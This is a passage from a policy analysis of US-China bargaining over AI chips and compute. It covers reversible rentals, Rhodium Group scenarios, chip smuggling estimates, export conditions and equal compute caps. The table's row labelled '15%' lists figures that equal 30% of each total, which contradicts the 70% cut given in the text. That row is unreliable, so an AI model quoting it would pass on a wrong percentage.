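The obstacle is that Beijing values relief less when it can be reversed. It is already wary of H200s because it fears being cut off, and rented chips are even easier to cut off. China would prefer a concession that still helped it if America broke the deal, while Washington would prefer one it could withdraw. Fixed-term rentals with penalties for ending them early might be a compromise, as might memory deliveries that grew as inspectors gained experience.

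Rhodium Group's transactional scenario gives an idea of how much lead the United States would lose by giving China access to more compute. With Chinese companies renting through American cloud firms, the compute gap would be 7:1 in 2027 instead of 12:1. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, that difference is worth log(12/7)/log 15 of a year, or a little over two months of American lead. Rhodium's scenario is a commercial bargain, though, and does not require China to slow its AI. If Washington gave away access in a trade deal, it could not later offer the same access in exchange for restraint.

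Rhodium also says that either of its scenarios would first require closing the routes for smuggling and unregulated rentals. An exchange of chips for limits would require the same. At the 2025 rate, smugglers bring in about 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, almost two-thirds of what the H200 instalments would provide. Chinese companies that can get so many chips without accepting limits have less reason to agree to any.

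Under the AI Overwatch Act, Congress could also block sales that an administration had promised Beijing. None of the three bills that Amodei backed aims to tie exports to the buyer's own AI safeguards. BIS could do so by regulation, since its H200 policy already sets conditions for Chinese buyers. It could, for example, require a buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities and let outside experts check the results. This would not slow China by itself, but inspectors could verify the testing more easily than a slowdown, and the requirement would build on the exchange of testing practices that Bessent has planned.

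#### Apply equal compute caps to both countries

A cap would limit how much compute each developer may use to improve its models. It sounds fairer than the other options, but an "equal" cap can mean two things. OpenAI's compute can illustrate the difference. The company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used about half of them for research and training. Suppose a leading Chinese laboratory has a fifth as much compute and divides it the same way.

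| | American company | Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training before the cap | 850,000 | 170,000 |
| Each may use 15% of its own compute | 255,000 | 51,000 |
| Each may use up to 255,000 | 255,000 | 170,000 |

If both developers cut their research compute by the same percentage, 70%, the fivefold gap remains. If they instead accept the same absolute cap, the American company makes the same cut and the Chinese laboratory makes none. Beijing would prefer the cap, and Washington the percentage cut. As in 1972, the negotiators would probably have to settle on unequal numbers that both sides could call fair.

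A working cap would make chip controls less important. If a Chinese laboratory may use only a fixed amount of compute for research, extra chips can serve its customers but cannot legally speed up its next model. Washington could then relax the controls at less risk, which would give China something in return for complying.

If China broke the agreement, the danger would come from chips that the cap had left in other uses, which a company can move to research fairly quickly. America would have far more of these chips, which protects it against Chinese cheating but leaves China exposed if the agreement breaks down. If Washington sold China more chips to reassure Beijing, China could later switch them to research, and Washington could not take them back.

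Inspectors would also need to know how many chips each country has. China would have to declare perhaps 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, more than twice the cap in the example, and admit to a trade that Chinese companies have good reason to hide. Leicht notes that the industry has yet to agree even on what a slowdown should limit. The limit could apply to model capabilities, compute use, or how companies divide their resources between research and customers. Chip counts would help enforce a limit on compute, but they wouldn't detect better methods, which have driven much of the recent progress.
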